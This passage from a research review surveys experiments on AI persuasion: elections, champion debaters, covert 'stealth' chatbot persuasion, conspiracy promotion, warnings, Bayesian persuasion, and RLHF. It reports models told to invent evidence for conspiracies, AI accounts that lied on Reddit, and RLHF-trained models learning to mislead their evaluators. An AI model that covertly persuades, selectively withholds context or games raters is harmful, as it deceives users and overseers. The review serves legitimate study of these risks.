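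In a study published in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Each chatbot argued for one of the leading candidates. In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effects in Canada and Poland were about ten points, perhaps because Americans had already heard a lot about both candidates. The researcher Lukasz Olejnik notes on his blog that the chatbots became less persuasive when Lin's team told them to avoid factual claims.

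Lin and colleagues concluded that their chatbots had moved voters more than video advertisements usually do. Chen and colleagues object that the figures for advertisements came from earlier experiments with different participants, so they compared the two directly, using a campaign video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The video raised support by 13.5 points and the chatbots by 20.3. The chatbots had more time, though, since the video lasted a minute at most and a typical conversation had seven exchanges.

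### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could be more persuasive than people who are good at persuasion. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated how much they agreed with a position on UK policy, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

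The researchers gave the human experts several advantages. They recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten positions that everyone would argue for, had three weeks' notice and eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Other persuaders had done well in a three-week online tournament with 1,154 contestants. The 19 professional canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations each.

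| Persuader | Rise in agreement compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and length | About 10 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

None of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments was reliably more persuasive than the AI. Among participants who began by opposing a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

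To help the debaters catch up, the researchers then gave 43 of them two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could argue with it, read its instructions, and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could be chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

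When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it no longer beat the coached debaters but tied with them. Without those limits, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. The limits also reduced the number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation from 37 to about 12. The AI therefore seems to have argued about as well as a very good debater, but with five times as many words.

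This experiment changed speed and length together, so it does not show which mattered more. It may also have been a little unfair to the humans, who could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. A campaigner with prepared answers might do better.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims was a worse predictor, because false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones. People whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had lied. So participants showed almost no ability to tell true claims from false ones, although people are fairly good at judging news headlines. They had little chance to check dozens of claims in 15 minutes, and the researchers suggest that the speed also left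 them less time to think of counter-arguments.

Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

### From opinions to actions

People can change a survey rating without acting differently, so in their fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. They compared the AI with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. On average, people who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

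In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), a writer at the research organisation Forethought objects that we may learn little about larger gifts from decisions about part of £1. The canvassers also had to work by text, so participants couldn't hear or see them. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

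For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 adults in the UK and had chatbots argue for one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their names and email addresses, and agree to receive messages from the campaign. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

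The chatbots that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of models and instructions, and their effects on opinions had almost no correlation with their effects on signatures (0.05). The second experiment tested eight strategies. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but raised signatures the least, by 16.2 points. A strategy that combined several techniques, such as emotional appeals and helping people plan when to act, raised them by 23.7 points.

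With only eight strategies, all of them fairly effective, a modest correlation would be easy to miss. But there is also a plausible reason for opinions and actions to respond differently. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but increased signing mainly among people who already did. Canvassers also find it easier to get supporters to vote than to convert opponents. So someone who had learned to hold on to her opinions might still be persuaded to act by a chatbot that agreed with her and urged her to do so.

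### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, people sat down to talk about a subject that the researchers had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose the subjects themselves. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and file uploads, and invited nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, during which users came to trust the chatbot slightly more, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

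- The stealth group (1,422 people) used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.
- The control group (1,106 people) used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- The single-conversation group (632 people) also used the ordinary chatbot. At the end of the eight weeks, they had one conversation with a different chatbot that openly argued against their view.

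The secret instructions told the chatbot to raise basic income at most once in a conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. For example, a user who asked about losing a job to automation might read that a basic income was one possible remedy. The researchers chose the topic because it comes up easily in talk about work and money and few Americans have firm views on it.

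Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which is only just distinguishable from zero. One open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a vote. The open conversation shifted 21% of the votes to the side the chatbot argued for, while covert persuasion shifted about 1%, which could be due to chance. Everyone in the open conversation group had the conversation, so its persuasion rate was at least 21%, compared with around 1.4% for a single political advertisement.

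#### Why the message seldom arrived

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to see the message, but after five weeks only a third had. People mostly wanted help with other things. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, and everyday money and work topics in 4.5%. The researchers then added an economic news story to every user's home page, followed by suggested questions about money, and the share who had seen the message rose to 60% by the end of the study. The chatbot would have had even fewer chances to deliver messages on other political subjects, since only 0.3% of conversations concerned immigration and 0.04% abortion.

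Lack of exposure explains only part of the result, because more exposure did not increase the effect. The researchers used people's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings for persuasion each person would give the chatbot. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but covert persuasion had about the same small effect on both groups. After adjusting for the people it never reached, the researchers estimate an effect of only 0.068 SD.

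The stealth messages were probably too short to have much effect. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences that mentioned basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical open one. The comparison was also between one brief mention and two, a difference too small to show what ten long conversations would do. The chatbot's models were able to persuade people, since each changed attitudes to basic income by more than half a standard deviation when it argued openly in a separate test.

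Timing may exaggerate the contrast between open and covert persuasion. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, while people in the covert group might have read their last argument weeks earlier. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. In an earlier test on the same platform, participants paid to discuss social media changed their views by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD of that change remained after three weeks. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income had faded at the same rate, it would still have been about 0.2 SD, six times the covert effect.

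#### How far users noticed

The stealth group was slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot seemed biased (by 0.12 SD) or was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD). The open conversation raised suspicion of persuasion by 1.55 SD, so the covert attempt was hard to notice by comparison. The covert attempt also left trust in the chatbot unchanged.

People in the stealth group were a little less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it, and Velez and colleagues argue that a company that tried this would lose customers. The stealth group did not send fewer messages during the trial, but the researchers paid all participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, so unhappy users had a reason to stay.

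The researchers say their results could overstate or understate how persuasive a chatbot would be in ordinary use. Persuasion would probably be harder on a more divisive subject, and ordinary users would give a chatbot fewer chances to persuade them than people who were paid to talk to it. But a determined company could train its model to persuade instead of only instructing it to, and most people would have used its chatbot for longer than four weeks. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might meet persuasive messages, which may have made them more wary.

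### Attention as the bottleneck

Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, thinks getting people's attention is harder than being persuasive. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with AI costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is modest, even though AI can write an argument for almost nothing.

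Simon and Altay (2025) make a similar case about the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, arguing that the predicted effects of AI did not appear and that politicians' own willingness to lie mattered more. Voters have long-held loyalties and many other things to read and watch, and even repeated messages may not overcome this. The paper cites an experiment in which 1.7 million Americans each saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with very little effect on whether they voted. However, the chatbots of 2024 were weaker than those that beat the debaters, and advertisements, unlike chatbots, cannot answer questions.

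In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looks for effects of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet Republicans did worse than the polls had predicted. One campaign used chatbots to text voters. 1.7% of them replied, and between 10 and 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At those rates, if the campaign had texted 100,000 people, 170 to 340 would have stayed that long, and changing one in five of their votes would have gained it 34 to 68 votes.

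Tadepalli's figures on text messages are better evidence than his figures on advertisements, because an advertisement made with AI is still an advertisement and polls can be wrong for many reasons. He also notes that none of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on such operations reached much of an audience. But OpenAI could report only the operations it had caught, and those used 2024 models.

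AI has persuaded people outside paid experiments when it had their attention. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. University of Zurich researchers secretly used AI-run accounts to join these discussions, and Linch reports that the accounts seem to have changed more minds than about 98% of human users. The accounts also lied, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. Linch still gives more weight to the lack of visible effects elsewhere, and guesses that AI's overall ability to influence people is between an ordinary person's and a typical professional's.

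Attention may become less scarce as people consult AI about more of their decisions. Velez and colleagues acknowledge this, although they cite figures showing that people still seldom discuss politics with chatbots. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for advice on how to vote. But at that rate, a chatbot that held 100 million conversations a week would get about 10,000 such requests, from people who wanted an answer and would probably read it. These requests are more like the open conversation in the experiment than the covert one, because the chatbot wouldn't have to change the subject or keep its argument to two sentences. The same is true when someone asks which pension to choose or whether to take a medicine.

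The weak effect of covert persuasion also doesn't show that people have learned to resist AI. Velez and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, so the stealth group was presumably as easy to persuade as the open-conversation group. The open-conversation group had been using a chatbot for twelve weeks by then, and a single conversation still changed about one vote in five.

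## Whether users adjust their trust in persuasive AI

According to premise 4 of the adaptation argument, persuasive AI resembles earlier media in the ways that matter for learning. If so, users would gradually lose trust in a chatbot that misleads them. In some experiments people did become more cautious, usually because someone had warned them or they had caught a mistake. But people who don't notice that a chatbot has misled them have no reason to become cautious, and may even think better of it afterward.

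### Trust in a chatbot that misleads

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true, discussed it with a chatbot for about five to ten minutes, and then rated their confidence again. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for or against the theory. In three of the four experiments, they allowed it to invent evidence. An automated fact-check classed about nine in ten of the theories as false.

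For the first experiment, the researchers removed nearly all the safeguards from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. This version raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against one. The difference in size between these effects could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o with its usual safeguards had almost the same effects, and it tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers had told it to.

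Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people whose chatbot had promoted the theory and by 0.37 among those whose chatbot had argued against it. The gap is small (0.09 SD), and in the second experiment a gap of the same size was not quite statistically significant. Still, if people had been adjusting their trust correctly, it should have risen more among those whose chatbot had argued against the theory. Participants also thought that the chatbot promoting the theory had given stronger arguments and more new information, and they considered it no more biased than the other. This may be partly because they had picked theories they half believed, so the first chatbot agreed with them and the other told them they were wrong.

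Other results from these experiments are more encouraging. In the first experiment, 16% of the people whose chatbot argued against the theory moved at least 40 points towards the chatbot's position, compared with 7% of those whose chatbot promoted the theory. The chatbot promoting the theory mostly convinced people that it might have some truth to it, while the chatbot arguing against it convinced a smaller number to largely give it up.

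Corrections also worked. After the conversation, the researchers told people that the chatbot had misled them, and a second chatbot then rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. However, the correction came within minutes, from a chatbot that had access to the whole earlier conversation. Participants may simply have believed whichever chatbot they had talked to last.

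In the final experiment, 1,272 people wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. When the chatbot had argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. Chatbots that promoted a theory increased willingness to post in its favour by at most 9 points, and even that increase could be due to chance. People may want to be surer of a claim before they make it in public, where being wrong could embarrass them. This caution could slow the spread of a false belief, but it doesn't help people who already hold it.

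### Arguing back

People resist persuasion partly by thinking of objections, and they seem to do this less when they believe they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. Some thought they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

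In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person. Many said that it could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance, so they saw little point in trying to persuade it. They may be partly right. MIT Sloan describes a study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged a language model's answers to a business case, and it defended its original answers more strongly as they pushed harder. But arguing can protect people even when it doesn't change the AI's position, because they have to work out their own reasons. Most people don't care much about when others exercise, and they might defend their politics or religion more stubbornly.

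Tomaino's result casts doubt on the idea that people will be safe as long as they know they are dealing with AI. Altman told the senators that people need to know this, and the European Union's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans. Everyone read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it.

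About 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average, and the label made no significant difference. Compared with no label, the margin of error for the AI label's effect ran from a reduction of about 1.7 points to an increase of about 2 points, so any effect is probably small. The experiment ran in the summer of 2024, and people may react differently now that they know more about AI.

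Earlier studies of AI labels had found mixed effects. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, people in one experiment judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. In another, people disliked vaccine messages with an AI label, although the messages were highly effective. People can think poorly of a message and still be influenced by it, which is why Gallegos and colleagues measured support for the policy before and after reading. Readers can learn from a label who wrote a message but not whether the writer left anything out, so they have little reason to discount a message that seems well argued.

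### What warnings change

Warnings about an AI's motives have worked better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. People discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in one experiment, and one of 15 political questions, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with xAI's Grok 4.5 in the other. The chatbot argued against the participant's view, or took a side at random if the participant had no clear view. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that language models can have motives other than giving accurate information, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

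The warning reduced attitude change by 48% (margin of error 37% to 60%), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The exact percentage is hard to interpret because no comparison group had an unrelated conversation. People who give an extreme answer the first time often give a milder one later, even if nobody has argued with them. If that happened here, the warning prevented more than 48% of the actual persuasion. In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this reduced attitude change no more than the general warning did.

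This is good evidence that a warning of a few sentences can make people harder to persuade for the next several minutes. It doesn't show whether the warning made them better at judging what a chatbot tells them, because every chatbot in the experiments was trying to change their minds. No group had a chatbot that gave balanced information or corrected a clear mistake. General trust in AI did not fall significantly, so the warning may have affected only how people responded to political arguments. But people can report the same general trust in AI as before and still reject an answer they should have accepted.

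Orchinik and Rand also tested political attitudes, on questions that usually have reasonable arguments on both sides. A warning might affect people differently when they want a fact, such as whether two medicines are safe together. The participants saw the warning once, just before they needed it. If it appeared at the top of every chat, they might learn to ignore it, as internet users did with banner advertisements. Outside a study, someone would also have to choose to show the warning, and a campaign that runs its own chatbot to win votes has no reason to do so unless a law requires it.

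#### When the AI is right

Another experiment shows how suspicion can make people less accurate. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control increases the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, tried to persuade each of them of the economists' view in a three-round conversation. Among people who received no warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and 34% abandoned the belief completely.

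Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training material leaned towards the political party they opposed. The fullest version of this message added facts about Altman and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. This made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive, and only 22% of people abandoned the mistaken belief. They wrote and argued more, which Tomaino's participants failed to do, but here they were often arguing against a better-supported view.

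Democrats read that ChatGPT leaned to the right, and Republicans read that it leaned to the left. The facts about Altman were true, since he had given money to politicians on both sides, but each participant saw only the facts that would worry them. The researchers made both groups more suspicious of the same chatbot for opposite reasons. Neither group learned how often the chatbot's economic claims were right, so their trust was not better calibrated. A politician could use the same method to get supporters to ignore accurate corrections.

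A more neutral warning had no detectable effect. It said that AI systems may still be biased despite their designers' efforts, and that people should treat them as helpful tools rather than final authorities. Perhaps people disregard the possibility of honest error but become alert when told, as in Orchinik and Rand's warning, that a chatbot might be manipulating them. This is a guess, because the two experiments also used different subjects.

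#### Warnings during the conversation

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) asked 488 people to seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. During the conversation, some of them saw on-screen warnings that pointed out the chatbot's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives and explained how these might influence them. The beliefs of those who saw the warnings moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim.

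All the conversations in this experiment were manipulative, so it does not show how often such a system would raise a false alarm about honest advice, or what people would do if it did. When 12 volunteers tried an early version with a permanent panel listing every tactic so far, most found it overwhelming and rarely used it. Depending on this system may be sensible, but it means trusting a second machine to judge the first, which is different from learning to spot manipulation oneself.

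| Experiment | What people learned about the AI | What the AI argued for | Change in persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | It wrote the message | A policy few people had firm views on | None detected |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison, neutral warning | It may be biased despite its designers' efforts | The view of most economists | None detected |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison, fullest party warning | It leans towards the party they oppose | The view of most economists | 28% less |
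| Orchinik and Rand | It may be trying to persuade or manipulate them | Usually the opposite of their political view | 48% less |
| Smith and colleagues | Which tactics it was using and why | A harmful hidden aim | 78% less |

The experiments used different models, subjects and measures, so their percentages can't be used to rank the methods. None compared how people given the same warning responded to a truthful AI and a deceptive one.

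### What people learn from repeated use

One experiment did make that comparison, though without warning participants about manipulation, and they seem to have learned something. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Most of the quiz takers had a partner who sent them advice, either another person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and the human partners earned money for persuading them. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that the advice might not be helpful.

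People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right. The score was 82% when Claude argued for the right answers and 55% when it argued for wrong ones. People followed 89% of Claude's good advice and 46% of its bad advice, compared with 85% and 35% when the partner was human. A rough calculation from these averages gives a d′ of about 1.3 for Claude's advice and 1.4 for human advice, which means people were about equally good at telling good advice from bad but were more willing to believe Claude.

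Claude's advantage over the human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each further question, so by the tenth it would have been about 4 points. People became less likely to follow Claude when it argued for wrong answers, by about 1.6 points per question, while the decline for right answers was about 0.5 points and could be chance. This is what we would expect if people were becoming more discerning rather than just more suspicious. A later test with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 showed the same pattern.

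Liu and colleagues think people learned by catching the AI in a mistake. They counted a mistake as caught when a quiz taker remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. People followed Claude's advice 73% of the time before catching a mistake and 61% afterwards. The people who caught mistakes probably knew more about the subjects, which could explain some of this difference. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because catching a human partner in a mistake made almost no difference to how often people later followed that partner's advice.

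The quiz made learning unusually easy. Half of the advice was deliberately wrong, and all of it came from the same partner in a single session. Many questions were trivia, so people sometimes knew the answer, and they could earn money by paying attention. Even so, Claude was still slightly ahead at the end.

People who use AI a lot may have learned to resist its persuasion through everyday use. Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments and found that frequent AI users were harder to persuade, while people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. However, they measured belief shifts in both directions combined, so frequent users may have been resisting good arguments as much as bad ones. They may also have been more resistant before they ever used AI. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) also reports that people's convictions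 stayed fairly stable over repeated conversations with AI, though this too may have been stubbornness.

#### Five days of advice

When people cannot easily check an AI's answers, familiarity seems to increase their trust. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind asked 992 people to discuss personal relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had summaries of the earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on the participant's survey answers, and a third's had no personal information.

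In all three groups, as the days passed, people found the chatbot more competent and useful, felt closer to it, and became more willing to take its advice. The daily increases were small, between about 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, but they added up. Personalisation made little difference to most of these trends. On the first day, people were less willing to take advice from chatbots instructed to personalise their replies, perhaps because the personalisation felt intrusive, but the gap narrowed during the week.

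By the end, participants were more comfortable asking an AI for advice than asking an acquaintance, a friend or an expert. In two of the groups, they had also become less comfortable asking other people, but not in the group whose chatbot had the survey profile. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this chatbot seemed more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend.

This growing trust may have been justified, because the researchers did not tell the chatbot to mislead anyone and its advice may have been good. But five days is hardly enough time to find out whether advice about repairing a strained friendship works. The participants could tell whether the conversations were pleasant and seemed sensible, and they probably based their trust on that. The voters in the eight-week field experiment may have done the same.

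### Mistakes that users never discover

Kahneman and Klein said that intuition needs regular cues and prompt feedback, which fits the difference between the quiz and the relationship advice. Quiz takers sometimes knew that the AI was wrong, but people asking about a friendship usually could not know. Komissarov (2026) bases a teaching method on this point in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*. He hypothesizes, from informal observation of students in his AI courses, that students need to experience an AI's failures, because someone who has only heard that AI makes things up will be less careful than someone it has fooled. Liu and colleagues' results support this hypothesis. But Orchinik and Rand's participants became harder to persuade just from reading a warning, so instruction alone must have some effect, at least briefly.

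In ordinary use, people discover some kinds of AI mistakes much more often than others. A programmer finds out that AI-written code is wrong when the code crashes, but Costello and colleagues' participants learned that their chatbot had misled them only because the researchers told them. Users may also like a conversation that misled them. Komissarov cites an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which found that users rated conversations higher when they were more likely to distort the users' beliefs or decisions.

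A rough calculation shows how slowly users could learn about a chatbot's mistakes. Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of its answers wrong and a user discovers one in ten of these mistakes. She will discover one mistake in every 200 answers, or one every 40 days if she asks five questions a day. She would need to discover several to judge how far to trust the chatbot on any particular subject.

By then, the company may have replaced the model. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that Google had released four models in seven weeks. Users may not switch to every new model, but they don't always choose when to switch. While Costello and colleagues were collecting data for their last experiment, Google replaced the model they were testing, Gemini 3 Pro, with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

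The same experiment shows how much models can differ. The researchers told four of them to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence, but did not remove their safeguards. This is how they behaved, with the share of their claims that an automated fact-check rated as false:

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | False claims when told to promote it | Change in belief (points) |
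|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14 |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, so people believed the theory less afterward. Its predecessor GPT-4o promoted theories almost every time. A user who had learned to be suspicious of GPT-4o would have been too suspicious of GPT-5.2, and one who had learned to trust GPT-5.2 would have been wrong to trust Grok 4 as much. German radio listeners had a similar problem when the Nazis took over familiar stations, but AI models change several times a year.

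Some lessons apply to any model, such as that an AI may have instructions to persuade. But to decide how much to trust a particular answer, people also need to know how reliable the current model is on that subject and what its instructions are.

### Why calibration does not fully protect people

Even if users overcame all these difficulties and trusted every source exactly as much as it deserved, a persuader could still get them to do what it wanted. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves this with an example about a prosecutor and a judge. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. She wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, whether or not the defendants are guilty.

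A hypothetical prosecutor brings 100 defendants before a judge, 30 guilty and 70 innocent. With no evidence, the judge acquits them all, because each is more likely to be innocent than guilty. If the prosecutor uses a perfect test, she convicts the 30 who are guilty. But he can get more convictions with a less accurate test, so he chooses one that flags every guilty defendant and 30 of the innocent ones.

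| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, so the judge convicts | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Not flagged, so the judge acquits | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The judge knows how the test works, and uses Bayes's rule to calculate how likely a flagged defendant is to be guilty:

P(guilty | flagged) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%

This is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor chose the test to get convictions. Flagging more innocent people would not help him. If the test flagged 35 innocent people, only 30 of the 65 flagged defendants would be guilty, about 46%, and she would acquit all 65.

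The judge is perfectly calibrated. She is 50% sure that each flagged defendant is guilty, and half of them are. She is certain that the others are innocent, and they all are. But the test has not made her decisions better. She is right about 70 of the 100 defendants, because she convicts 30 who are guilty and acquits 40 who are innocent. She would also have been right about 70 if she had ignored the test and acquitted everyone. With the test, the prosecutor gets 60 convictions instead of none, and 30 of the people sent to prison are innocent.

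The result depends on several assumptions:

- The judge and the prosecutor agree at the start that 30% of defendants are guilty.
- The judge knows which test the prosecutor chose and how often it flags innocent people.
- The prosecutor has to report the result honestly, even when it hurts his case.
- The judge convicts when the two possibilities are equally likely. If she needed slightly more than 50%, he could choose a test that flagged slightly fewer innocent people, and would still get nearly 60 convictions.
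- She has no other evidence and cannot order a test of her own.

A conversation with a chatbot meets few of these conditions. The chatbot doesn't have to report everything it finds, and the user seldom knows how it chose its facts. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* extends the theory to cases where the persuader can sometimes decide what a supposedly official report says. A fully rational user would allow for this and trust the chatbot less, which could make it less persuasive than the prosecutor. Costello and colleagues' results suggest that real users often don't allow for it. Those users can end up worse off than if they had heard nothing.

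The example shows that a persuader who controls what evidence people see can influence them even if it never lies and they trust it no more than they should. A shopping assistant could do this by recommending every good product and as many bad ones as it could while keeping its recommendations worth following. The example does not predict how persuasive AI will be.

In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. When asked to promote a conspiracy theory, the model then raised belief by 4.6 points, about a third as much as in the first experiment, partly because it sometimes refused or ended up arguing against the theory. Belief still rose even though only about 6% of the model's supporting claims were clearly false. The model could pick out suspicious facts and leave out the context that explained them.

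## Whether the people who evaluate AI can judge it

Someone who accepts a chatbot's wrong answer mainly harms herself. An overseer's mistakes can affect everyone who later uses the model, because AI companies train models on overseers' ratings and use overseers' test results to decide what to release. If premise 4 of the adaptation argument holds for overseers, they will learn from experience which answers deserve approval. They also have to keep learning, because their ratings change the model.

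### Training on approval

Companies train most chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three main steps:

1. The model writes several answers to a question, and people rate them or choose the best one.
2. The company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings, because paying people to rate millions of answers would cost too much.
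3. The company adjusts the first model so that it writes more answers of the kind the reward model scores highly.

If people's approval is the only signal, nothing in these steps measures whether an answer is right. Let p be the share of the model's answers that are right, H the share of right answers that raters approve, and F the share of wrong answers that they approve. The model's approval rate is then

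A = pH + (1 − p)F

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and raters approve 70% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 55%. If the wrong answers became more convincing and raters approved 65% of them, the overall rate would rise to 67.5% even though the model was no more accurate. To reach the same rate by being right more often, the model would have to raise its accuracy from 50% to about 92%. On hard questions, a model may learn to give convincing answers much more easily than correct ones.

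Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. For the reading task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, after seeing the model's argument for one of them. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

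| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | All judgements that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, from ratings of similar arguments | 41% → 65% | 43% → 59% |
| Reading, from the general preferences of chatbot users | 47% → 70% | 41% → 48% |
| Programming, from two simple tests | 30% → 48% | 31% → 46% |

The training hardly improved the models' accuracy. In the first reading experiment, evaluators did worse than chance after the training. They used the full three minutes both before and after it, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so the evaluators were not making less effort.

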